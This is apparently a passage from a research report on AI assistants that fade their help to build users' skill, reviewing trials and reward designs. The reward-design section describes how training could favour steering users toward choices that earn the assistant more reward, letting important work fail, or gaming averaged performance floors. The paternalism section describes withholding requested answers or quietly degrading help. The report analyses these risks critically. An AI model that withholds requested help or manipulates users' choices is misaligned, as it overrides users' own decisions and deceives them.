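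Chung and colleagues then examined how the system might have helped. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive sequence spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. Time accounted for an estimated 0.185 standard deviations and attempts, in a separate analysis, for 0.149, leaving almost none of the effect unexplained in either case. But the study didn't randomly assign students to work longer, so something else, such as growing interest in the subject, could have raised both effort and exam scores. The researchers don't claim that the link is causal.

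They also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching style, while keeping the rule against direct answers, and found no meaningful difference in exam results. In this course at least, the choice of problem seems to have mattered more than how the chatbot discussed it.

The trial is good evidence that a trained system can improve what people do alone, measured months later and under supervision. Because both groups received help under the same rules throughout, it is only weak evidence about fading. It does suggest that keeping the help constant while making the problems harder is another way to leave more of the work to the learner.

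An assistant at work can rarely do that, because the analyst's company gives her the problems. The assistant can only decide how much of each problem to leave to her, which the system in Taipei never had to decide.

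## How does rewarding independence conflict with rewarding completed tasks?

An assistant that fades its help completes fewer of the user's tasks at first, and a reward that counts only completed tasks never compensates for that loss. Developers can add a reward for what the user can do alone, but they have to decide how many completed tasks a gain in skill is worth. Researchers who trained systems for each aim and tested them on people found it much easier to improve immediate success than learning.

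### Four weaker reports

Suppose one assistant always writes the query for an analyst's Monday report. Her report is right every week, but she would get it right alone only 20% of the time. A second assistant gradually withdraws its help. Her chance of a correct report is 60% on the first Monday, then 70%, 80% and 90% on the next three. From the fifth Monday, her reports are always right, and she would get them right alone 90% of the time.

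Fading costs 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 1.0 completed report. After that, the two assistants complete equally many.

Now add an independence reward:

reward for each Monday = assisted success + λ × independent success

Here λ is the value of being able to do the report alone, compared with having it done. (The rehabilitation robots put a price on assistance instead, which needs no test of skill but also penalizes help that teaches.) From the fifth Monday, the fading assistant earns λ × (0.9 − 0.2) more than the other. Ignoring any gains in the first four weeks, the cost takes this long to repay:

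| λ | Extra reward per Monday | Mondays needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 143 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2 |

Training often discounts later rewards, which makes fading harder to justify. If each Monday counts for 10% less than the one before, fading loses 0.90 in reward and, with λ = 0.1, its later gains add up to only 0.46, however long the episode lasts.

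### Why a longer horizon isn't enough

With λ = 0, a longer episode doesn't give the assistant a reason to teach her, because the assistant is always there to write the query. It would give a reason only if her skill affected the reward.

Rewarding independence conflicts with rewarding completed tasks in a model that Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) analyse in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. An algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor sees, and the doctor makes the final prediction. In one example, the doctor greatly overestimates the importance of the most informative of three tests. If the algorithm shows her all three, her first prediction has an error of 0.2525, but she learns from it and makes no errors afterwards. If it leaves out the test she overestimates, her error is 0.0925 at first and 0.09 every time after.

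If the doctor will see only one or two patients, leaving out the test gives a lower total error. If she will see three or more, teaching her to use the test does. Noti and colleagues prove that an algorithm that gives enough weight to the future will always choose the most informative tests. It needs no separate reward for helping the doctor learn, because it relies on her to make the prediction.

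The analyst's assistant could have a similar reason to teach if it were sometimes unavailable. Suppose it is down one Monday in 50, and the reward includes her reports on those days too. Her extra skill then adds an average of 0.7/50, or 0.014, reports per Monday, and fading makes up for its initial loss in reward after about 70 Mondays, or 16 months. If the assistant is down only one Monday in 500, this takes more than 13 years. The developer would also have to find out how her reports turned out when she worked without the assistant.

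*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm facing this problem. Keeping a worker involved lowers output now but preserves the skill the firm needs when the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs that skill less often, but the worker also gets less practice at handling failures, so the firm has to involve her more to maintain the same skill.

Skill can also matter while the assistant is working, because the analyst may catch its mistakes. A model by Caosun and Aral, set out in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), includes this effect. If u is the share of the work a person gives to AI and S is her skill, her output is:

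output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, β is how much more it contributes when a skilled person uses it, and γ sets how quickly further delegation becomes less useful. Skill, S, moves towards (1 − u) times the person's potential, so someone who delegates 80% of the work ends up with 20% of the skill she could have had. If she delegates everything and β is zero, the result no longer depends on S, as when the analyst's assistant writes every query correctly.

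Even when skill affects output, someone has to choose how far ahead to count that output. *The Capability Transfer* assumes that a manager discounts the future at 33% a year, for a three-year evaluation period, and also tests a rate of 10% for a worker. The analyst will probably care about her skills for longer than her manager does.

### Three ways to combine the aims

The weighted-sum reward above is simple, but the developer has to choose λ, and the same λ can lead the assistant to treat users very differently. If fading raised a slower learner's independent success only from 0.2 to 0.3, it would take 100 Mondays with λ = 0.1 to make up for the same loss of reward. Training might therefore favour teaching quick learners and always answering for slow ones.

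A large λ causes a different problem, because the sum counts every task equally. Suppose leaving the analyst to struggle with the annual board report would raise her independent success by 0.05 on each of the next 50 Mondays. With λ = 1, that gain is worth 2.5 reports, so the assistant would let the board report fail. The developer could give important tasks more weight, but the assistant would have to identify them.

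A weighted sum can also pass over a sensible compromise. Over the first ten Mondays, the two assistants in the example would have these results, and suppose a third assistant gives constant hints:

| Assistant | Average success with help | Success alone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Gives constant hints | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Fades its help | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the reward is the first column plus λ times the second, always answering scores highest when λ is below about 0.14, and fading scores highest when it is above. No value of λ makes hints score highest, even if the developer thinks that 0.40 alone is enough and would rather protect the reports.

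The developer could instead maximize completed tasks subject to a floor on independent performance. With a floor of 0.40, always answering is ruled out and hints beat fading. (EDUARDO's pass-or-fail conditions look similar, but they limit what the tutor may write, not how well the student must do.)

However, the assistant could satisfy a floor on the average user's performance by fading its help for two users in seven and always answering for the other five. Across all users, independent success would average exactly 0.40 and success with help would average 0.97, slightly better than if everyone were given hints. Training would favour this arrangement, although most users would be no more able to work alone than before.

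The developer could close the loophole by applying the floor to each user, but tests of one person are noisy. With a floor of 0.50 and 16 test questions, someone whose true success rate is 0.60 would score below the floor about one time in seven and lose help she should have had. Some people may never reach the floor, and the assistant could keep withholding help from them without any benefit. A floor also gives the assistant no reason to prevent declines above it, so an analyst whose success rate started at 0.90 could drop to 0.50 without affecting the reward.

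Letting the user choose the goal avoids setting the same trade-off between independence and task completion for everyone. The assistant could earn a task-completion reward when the analyst chooses "get it done" and an independence reward when she chooses "teach me". But she would often be choosing with a report due, and half the students in one programming course turned off their tutor's guardrails at least once when they could.

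The assistant might also influence which goal she chooses. It earns 1.0 every Monday if she chooses "get it done", but only 0.2 at first and 0.9 at best if she chooses "teach me". If training includes the conversation in which she chooses, replies that steer her towards "get it done" will tend to earn more, and training will make them more common. The developer could reduce this problem by asking for her goal outside the conversation and comparing rewards only among users with the same goal.

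Her later choices may also depend on her earlier ones. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) uses a mathematical model of people who copy their more successful peers, gain skill by practising and lose it by relying on AI. In the model, a temporary increase in the benefit of AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave the whole population relying on it even after the benefit returns to its old level. The model uses no data from real users, but the mechanism is plausible for one person too. If the analyst chooses "get it done" for a year, switching to "teach me" will reduce the number of reports she finishes by more than it would have in January.

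### Policies learned from 142 people

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested a weighted sum with real people in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for them. For example, if the person wanted to become more flexible, a set with pilates was better than one with running.

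For each question, the system chose one of four kinds of help:

- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a recommendation with an explanation, shown only if the person asked for it

The recommendations were wrong about a quarter of the time. The reward was:

reward = (1 − λ) × correct answer now + λ × correct answer later without help

The researchers first gave 142 people help chosen largely at random. They then used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation, to work out from this data which help to give and when. One policy optimized accuracy (λ = 0) and another optimized learning (λ = 1). Each had separate versions for people with high and low "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

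They then tested these policies on 316 new people, and later on another 964. The baseline in this table always showed a recommendation with an explanation:

| Comparison | 316 people | 964 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy against baseline, on decisions during practice | Better for both groups | Better for both groups |
| Learning policy against baseline, on later decisions without help | No significant difference | No significant difference |
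| Learning policy against accuracy policy, on later decisions without help | Better only for people with low need for cognition | No significant difference |

Optimizing accuracy therefore worked consistently, while optimizing learning worked only for one group in one experiment, and only compared with a policy that wasn't designed to teach. In both experiments, people did not learn significantly more under the learning policy than when everyone was shown the answer with an explanation. The learning policy could still have had a moderate benefit. For people with low need for cognition in the first experiment, the estimated difference from the baseline was 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.48.

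The researchers gave the accuracy policy information that a real assistant would lack about whether the AI's recommendation was right, and the policy often showed nothing when the recommendation was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they made the simplification to keep other factors from affecting the results.

The researchers also had much less data on learning. Each of the 142 people answered 24 practice questions, but only six test questions after practice had begun. The researchers credited each kind of help with the answer to a later test question on the same concept, so one lucky guess could make several earlier decisions look good. The problem would be worse for an assistant at work, which would receive a finished report every Monday but a test result perhaps twice a year.

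The available actions were limited too. None of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much, so no algorithm could teach well by choosing among them. The explanations covered facts about exercises, for example that pilates improves flexibility, but not how to weigh one need against another, which the questions also required. The second experiment also had 15 practice questions, compared with 21 in the first, which left people less time to learn.

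In the second experiment, the researchers added a combined policy with λ = 0.5. It did about as well as the accuracy policy on accuracy and the learning policy on learning. However, no policy in that experiment produced significantly more learning than another in the overall comparison, so the result can't show whether the compromise succeeded or how much a real gain in learning would reduce accuracy.

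A fixed rule may have done better than the trained policies. Among people with low need for cognition, those who always saw explanations without recommendations learned more than those who always saw both (p = 0.04). But they also followed the AI's wrong advice more often, so they made worse decisions in those cases.

### Changing the help instead of the reward

If none of the available kinds of help teaches well, researchers can look for a better one. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, using the same exercise task. An ordinary explanation gives the reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive one explains why that choice is better than the one a person would probably make.

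An ordinary explanation for the analyst might be that the query finds each customer's earliest order and then keeps those from last week. A contrastive explanation would add that if she selected last week's orders first, every customer who ordered last week would look new. The contrastive explanation is more useful if she would have made that mistake.

In an experiment with 628 people, those who got contrastive explanations improved their unaided decisions significantly more than those who got ordinary ones, and their decisions with help were no less accurate. Contrasting the AI's choice with a random alternative seemed to teach less, though that difference was only marginally significant. The researchers tested only short-term learning, and they didn't train a policy to choose when to explain. But the result suggests that better help can reduce the trade-off between building skill and completing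 tasks.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) also finds some overlap between the two aims. Its re-analysis of 74 studies of people working with AI suggests that telling people how their decisions turned out, and explaining the AI's advice, can improve what people and AI achieve together. These comparisons are mostly between studies, so other differences in design could explain the results. The overlap makes sense where a person has to judge the AI's advice, as in the exercise task, but it disappears when the assistant is always right.

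### Letting small mistakes stand

Another approach is to keep the task safe while letting the person learn from minor mistakes. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Bragg and Brunskill (2020) call this learning-compatible performance support. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, works like the bumpers at a bowling alley, which keep the ball out of the gutter without aiming it.

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), who compared it with their own method in *Proximal State Nudging*, describe how it works. A Q-value is the total reward expected from taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The algorithm compares the learner's chosen action with the expert's:

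gap = Q-value of the expert's action − Q-value of the learner's action

The learner's action stands unless the gap exceeds a threshold, at which point the algorithm may substitute the expert's action, with a probability that rises with the gap. A pilot who holds the nose slightly too high would keep control, but the algorithm would probably override one who is about to stall. Because substitution is partly random, learners sometimes experience the results of larger mistakes too.

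The assistant might say nothing when the analyst writes a clumsy but correct query, but usually step in when her join is about to double the sales figures. The floor here is instead a minimum standard of work, which the assistant protects while leaving the analyst to practise whenever that standard is not at risk.

Bragg and Brunskill report that their algorithm led to much better learning in several tasks, including a complex flight control task, while still giving a high level of support. But according to Srivastava and colleagues, the algorithm assumes that the learner improves by Q-learning, as a computer program might. They describe their own studies as the first to test this kind of assistance with people, so the earlier results seem to come from simulated learners. It is unclear how far those results apply to a human pilot.

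The algorithm also needs accurate Q-values. A flight simulator can supply them because it can calculate what happens after a bad move, but it is hard to calculate how much a vague paragraph in the analyst's report will harm the company.

Srivastava and colleagues' method avoids some of these assumptions. It adds task reward and "learnability" with equal weights, estimating learnability as the learner's expected reward with assistance minus her expected reward without it. The method steers learners towards situations where that difference is large. In a simulated moon landing, simulated students learned more with this method than with Stochastic Q Bumpers, and performed about as well while they had help.

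The researchers then tested it with 60 people, 30 on a simulated racetrack and 30 parking a simulated car. On the track, people who had trained with the method improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as people who had ordinary shared control. But people who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than either group. The method beat solo practice on smoothness and closeness to an expert's driving, and it more than halved the number of collisions during practice.

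In the parking task, its advantage in learning was clear mainly when the car started at an unfamiliar angle. Ordinary shared control was even safer during practice. These results are tentative because each group had ten people and took its test within the same session. They still show the trade-off with real learners, since people who practised alone learned to drive faster but crashed more.

The learnability measure, success with help minus success without it, may not work well for a chat assistant. If the assistant succeeds at everything, the measure equals the user's failure rate when working alone. It would then be highest for tasks the user can't begin to do, which are often poor ones to learn from.

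### A coach that is paid only for independence

*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler position, treating coaching as a game between two players with different goals. The learner wants to perform well now, with help. The coach earns a reward based on how well the learner would perform if the coach stopped helping.

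That reward is hard to measure at every moment, so they train the coach in simulation and pay it for each change in the learner's skill:

reward at step t = skill at step t − skill at step t − 1

These rewards add up to the final skill minus the starting skill, so the coach earns nothing for finishing the present lap. The researchers can observe skill directly during training only because the learners are simulated. They chose the probabilities that a simulated learner improves after a success or a failure, or loses skill after a success. With real people, the coach estimates skill from how fast they get through each part of the course.

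In the trial, 33 people learned to race a drone in a simulator. Each flew two laps alone, 15 with one of three coaches, and two more alone:

| Coach | Fall in lap time | Fall in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to increase skill | 27.9% | 3.5 |
| Faded by a rule from the earlier racing experiment | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| Corrected people only when needed for safety or to complete the course | 6.2% | 1.1 |

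The trained coach's group improved significantly on its own starting scores. Its gains over the other coaches' groups were not statistically significant (p-values from 0.09 to 0.16), though Wang and colleagues describe them as significant. With 11 people per group, these differences could be due to chance, but they are promising because they all favor the trained coach.

A coach can ignore how the current lap goes because crashing a simulated drone does no harm, but the analyst's Monday report is real work. An assistant with this reward would have no reason to prevent a bad report unless the failure also slowed her learning, and it would be pursuing a goal she hadn't asked for.

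### Keeping control and gaining skill

Some researchers train assistants to leave more to the user even though teaching isn't their goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) describe one such coding assistant, Empower, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Empowerment here means how much a person's actions affect what happens next. A person affects little by typing a predictable line of code and a lot by choosing what the program should do. Empower therefore learns to write the predictable code and stop where the user has a decision to make.

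To train the assistant, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of code is. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch that stays above a chosen probability, which was 1/16 in the version people tested. If the next few words of the analyst's query have a combined probability of 0.70 and the words after them have a probability of 0.05, including both would lower the total to 0.035, which is below the minimum. Empower would learn to stop before the less predictable words, perhaps where she has to decide whether cancelled orders count.

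This requires no user ratings or guesses about what users want. It also requires little human writing, because another language model wrote the programs used in training.

In one study, 18 people each worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was Empower, and the other was the same model without this training, limited to short suggestions.

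| | Empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant. People preferred the assistant that wrote less, apparently because a larger share of what it wrote was what they wanted. In a separate test, Empower raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with another trained assistant. The programmer was also a language model, so this figure doesn't show how much better people would program with Empower.

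Ellis and colleagues measured control, which is different from skill, and didn't test what people could do after the assistant was gone. As with CoMeT, the analyst could make every decision while the assistant wrote every join.

Empower might write exactly the code the analyst needs to practise. A standard join is predictable to a language model trained on millions of them, even if she has never written one. The threshold depends on how predictable the code is to the model, so a novice and an expert who have typed the same thing get the same help, whereas fading would give them different amounts.

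*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well assistants support people's control over their lives, notes that learning can make people better able to shape their future. This link between learning and control depends on whether the assistant will still be there. An assistant that carried out the analyst's every decision would do very well if researchers measured how much she could influence her reports with its help, but measuring her influence without it would mostly measure her skill.

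### Ratings at the end of a chat

User ratings may not reward good teaching. At the end of a chat, the analyst can judge only whether the query works and how much effort it took. A complete answer does well on both, so a reward based on her rating may have nearly the same effect as setting λ to zero, even if the developer never chose to do that.

The evidence for this conflict is indirect. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with 964 people, those with high need for cognition felt they had learned more from the accuracy policy than from the learning policy, although their test scores did not differ significantly. Earlier studies Buçinca and colleagues cite found that making people decide before they saw the AI's advice reduced their reliance on bad advice, but people liked it less.

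Users don't always prefer more help. Participants in the Empower study preferred shorter suggestions that fitted what they were already writing. But they didn't have to struggle with anything they had asked the assistant to do, which a fading assistant sometimes requires. The analyst might rate the assistant more highly in July, after writing her own query during an outage, but that rating would cover six months of conversations, and the developer couldn't tell which ones had helped.

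## When should help not fade, and who should decide?

Help should usually stay when a person can count on having it and gains little from learning to do without it. It should also stay when a mistake now would do more harm than the practice would do good. If the skill mainly benefits the user, she should decide whether help fades. If other people depend on the skill, as patients depend on a doctor's, then a school, an employer or a profession may reasonably set the rule.

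### Help that is meant to stay

Pea distinguishes scaffolding, which fades, from distributed intelligence, which stays in place. His everyday examples of help that stays are stairs, chairs and planes. Stairs help people reach heights they couldn't reach unaided, and nobody expects people to learn to do without them. He also jokes about an alternative history of personal computing in which educators insisted that users eventually do everything without the computer.

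Pea suggests deciding which kind of help a tool should give by weighing the risk of losing the tool against the effort of learning to do without it. The answer depends partly on how much access people can count on. In 2004, he expected constant internet connections to shift the balance towards keeping the tools, and he called fading "a somewhat Puritanical concept".

But a skill can also be useful while the tool is working, which can change the result. Suppose learning to write the Monday query takes the analyst ten extra hours. The assistant is down one Monday a year, and she loses four hours if she can't write the query herself. Counting only outages, she would need two and a half years to recover the ten hours. Suppose the assistant's query also goes wrong unnoticed twice a year, and she loses eight hours each time. If she had the skill, she would catch both errors. She would then save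 20 hours a year in total and recover the ten hours in six months.

Whether someone should learn to work without a calculator depends on who is using it. An accountant totaling invoices gains nothing from giving up her calculator. A child learning what multiplication means may need to work without one, because later lessons build on that understanding.

A screen reader, which reads the text on a screen aloud for blind people, should never fade. A blind analyst's independent performance is what she can do with her screen reader but without the AI assistant. If one assistant did both jobs, a fading rule might wrongly treat her success in using the assistant's descriptions of charts as a sign that she no longer needed them.

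Someone with a small-claims form to fill in will probably never see one again, so learning to complete it would be wasted effort. She still needs to understand what she is signing, but an assistant can explain that while filling in the whole form. In an emergency, such as when a friend is bleeding heavily, people need complete instructions immediately. Help can fade in a first-aid course taken beforehand.

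A junior doctor reading scans is a harder case, because she benefits from the practice but the patient is harmed if she misses a tumour. The patient should get the most accurate reading available, which may mean using AI every time. But a doctor who always sees the AI's answer first may never learn to judge a scan. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, note that medical educators now call this risk "never-skilling". A hospital could ask her to record her own reading before she sees the AI's, and fade the help only on old scans with known diagnoses. She would then get practice without making any patient's reading less accurate.

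The analyst's case is less clear than any of these. She does the task every week, and her reports matter, though a late one wouldn't put anyone in danger. Whether the query is worth learning depends largely on her plans, which the assistant may not know.

### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. Suppose the analyst asks for a query and the assistant, which could easily write it, gives her a hint instead because she would learn more that way. She hasn't enrolled on a course, and she may have sensible reasons not to learn, such as starting a new job next month or preferring to spend the time on what the figures mean. Even if the assistant is right about what would teach her most, it has decided for her that learning matters more than her other uses of the time.

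Fading may do the most harm to the people who most need help. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners and make them more reliant on the system.

One objection is that full answers also shape people, often without their noticing. The Turkish students who practised with ChatGPT didn't realise that they were learning less. This is a good reason to tell the analyst how her habits are probably affecting her skills, but it doesn't justify overruling her once she knows.

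A better answer is to get her consent. Someone who turns on a study mode has chosen to get fewer answers, so the assistant isn't overriding her when it withholds one. But she has to know what she is agreeing to and be free to refuse. Clicking "accept" in January is weak evidence that she agreed to get only a hint the night before a board meeting. An employee may also feel unable to refuse a setting her manager chose.

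Developers can also make the setting visible and reversible. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) is a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality. Under it, help fades or intensifies as the user's competence changes, but she can see what the system is doing and can decline or override it. Piumsomboon connects these requirements to philosophical work on manipulation, some of which defines it as influence that people can't easily notice. By that definition, an assistant that quietly gave vaguer answers each month would be manipulating the analyst, even if she learned a lot.

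A visible setting might be a label reading "hints first", next to a button for the full answer. Many people would press the button, as half the students did in the programming course described earlier. This limits what fading can achieve, but some of them would switch to another chatbot if the button were removed.

She could also state a goal in advance, such as being able to write the query alone by July, so that a hint would help her toward something she chose herself.

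### Wanting to learn, but needing the answer tonight

Suppose the analyst set that goal in January and agreed to get hints first. On a Sunday evening in March, with her report due the next morning, she asks for the whole query. Her goal and earlier consent favour giving her a hint, but the setting is reversible, so she can still have the query.

The assistant should write the query. She knows more about the deadline than the assistant does, and her goal was to be able to write the query herself by July, not to write it every week until then. The assistant can still support that goal without asking much of her, by reminding her of it once before answering and offering her the same problem on old data later in the week. Piumsomboon describes a similar fitness calendar that prompts the user to confirm before she overrides her planned rest days.

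The answer might change if she had asked in January for a stricter rule, such as no full queries even if she begged. People bind themselves like this when they give their cigarettes to a friend. If the assistant gave in at her first complaint, it would break the agreement. Letting her cancel the rule at any time, with the change taking effect the next day, might be fairer than a flat refusal. The rule should still exempt work that other people are waiting for, because her colleagues never agreed to a late report.

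It is harder to know what to do if she makes the same request every week. Once she has asked for the full query on nine of the last ten Mondays, the assistant is no longer making an exception. It should show her the pattern and ask whether she still wants to learn. She can then either drop the goal or pick a better time to practise than the night before a deadline.

### Independence as skilled use of AI

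So far in this report, independence has meant doing the task without AI. A rival view is that people will nearly always have AI, so independence should mean using it skilfully and critically. On this view, the analyst should learn what to ask, how to judge the reply, and when to do the work herself. These skills depend on self-regulation, which means monitoring her own understanding and adjusting how she works.

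Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) report a version of this view in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, their review of teaching principles for AI agents. They point out that a chatbot already adapts its help from one message to the next, so it is hard to tell when to withdraw that help. They cite research suggesting that educators should focus less on managing the removal of support and more on helping students regulate their own use of AI. But they still recommend that AI systems withhold some answers and reduce support as students become more competent.

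*Distributed Cognition as a Lens to Understand the Effects of Scaffolds* offers some theoretical support for the rival view. It treats the transfer of responsibility to the learner as the ultimate goal of scaffolding, and fading as one way to promote that transfer. An analyst who decides what to count, instructs the assistant and checks the result has arguably taken on that responsibility, even if she never writes a join.

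The best evidence for teaching self-regulation comes from the fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues, in which some people saw messages about their own use of the assistant. The messages didn't tell them how much help to ask for. These were the average results for three of the five groups:

| Group | Problems where people asked for the full answer | Correct during practice | Correct on the unaided test |
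|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 68% | 65% |
| AI | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with messages | 13% | 79% | 67% |

People who got the messages did about as well when working alone as those who had practised without AI, and they solved more problems during practice. The assistant gave only guidance by default, which may help explain why people asked for so few full answers. But every group with AI had that default, so the experiment can't show how much it mattered.

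The participants knew they would be tested without AI, so they had a reason to practise that the analyst may not have. They also took the test straight after practising. Because they had no AI during the test, the experiment can't show whether they would have kept asking for less help once the messages stopped.

Help with self-regulation may need to fade too. Woollaston and colleagues warn that if an AI manages a student's reflection too closely, she may never learn to reflect without it. They add that students often give superficial answers to prompts to reflect, just to get past them.

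### Why keep the unaided skill?

One reason to keep unaided skills is that the assistant may be unavailable, but how much this matters depends on the job. The analyst can send her report a few hours late or use another company's assistant, while a nurse in intensive care may have only seconds to act.

A more general reason is that the analyst needs to be able to check the AI's work, and the rival view depends on this too. To use the assistant critically, she has to suspect double-counting when a total looks high and know where to look for it. A general habit of doubting AI won't be enough for her to discover that some customers appear twice in the table of regions. But she may not need to write a join from memory, and practice in reading and testing queries might help her more than writing them from scratch.

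The skills she needs for checking may also change. As assistants make fewer coding errors, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will probably come from incomplete requests, such as one that doesn't say whether cancelled orders count. Knowing the business would then matter more than knowing how to write the code.

Richardson and colleagues argue that designers should focus less on how much help an assistant gives and more on which parts of the work it leaves to the person. For instance, an assistant might point out that "first order" is ambiguous and leave the analyst to decide what it means. This division of labour would be permanent, so the help would not need to fade. Their argument is mainly theoretical, and they describe the evidence comparing such assistants with ones that do the whole job as limited and mixed. In a small study they cite, people whose chatbot answered every question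 did better on an immediate test than people whose chatbot taught by questioning, because most of the second group disengaged.

A profession also has to train new experts, even if its individual members would rather save time. Each junior doctor might reasonably let AI read the scans, but if they all did, the profession could eventually run out of people who can tell when the AI is wrong. Richardson and colleagues argue that judgement forms slowly, through the difficult work that people are most tempted to hand over.

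They acknowledge that no randomised trial has followed such abilities over the years they take to develop, and that it is unclear whether AI erodes skills people already have. But a shortage of experts would take years to fix, so waiting for conclusive evidence is risky. The main reason to require some unaided practice here is to protect future patients, so the charge of paternalism is much weaker than it is for withholding the analyst's query.

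### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about reliance and agency

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the published form of a document Anthropic uses in training to describe how it wants its Claude models to behave. It says that acceptable forms of reliance "are those that a person would endorse on reflection". It gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in her interest.

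Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. They describe supporting someone's growth as a form of care, but say people generally find paternalism and moralising disrespectful. They don't assume an unhelpful reply is safe.

This passage doesn't require Claude to reduce its help as a user improves. It would allow fading for an analyst who had said she wanted to learn, but it doesn't settle what Claude should do on Sunday night. Claude is supposed to balance what she wants from the conversation against her deeper goals, and she might endorse a different balance on Sunday than in July.

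The constitution also leaves part of the decision to businesses and other organisations that build products with Claude. They can stop users from changing its behaviour, so a school could presumably set up a tutor whose hints students can't turn off.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". The update also added default behaviours for supporting human agency.

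This definition doesn't require fading either. An assistant could strengthen the analyst's ability to act by teaching her to write the query, or by writing it for her so she can act on the figures. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. That seems to favour writing the query for her unless she has asked to learn.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. He criticised many of the new examples because their answers were too obvious to show what a model should do in difficult cases. A user who wants to learn but needs the answer tonight would make a more useful example.

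### When fading is the right default

Fading is a reasonable default when all of these conditions hold:

- The user has said that she wants the skill, or has taken on a role that requires it, such as a place on a course or a medical training post.
- She will need the skill often enough, or urgently enough, to justify the effort of learning it.
- Mistakes during practice are cheap, or someone will catch them before they do harm.
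- The assistant has seen enough of her unaided work to judge what she can do.
- She can see that help is fading, and she or a supervisor can restore it when necessary.

A mathematics tutor that sets practice problems can usually meet these conditions. The teacher can decide when to make exceptions, and Woollaston and colleagues want teachers to be able to adjust an AI agent's goals and limits during a lesson. The conditions also hold when the junior doctor reads old scans, but not when the doctor reads a patient's scan that nobody else will check.

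A general assistant talking to a new user usually can't tell whether most of these conditions hold, so it should give her the help she asks for. If she keeps bringing it the same kind of task, it can ask once whether she would like to learn to do it herself, and accept her answer.
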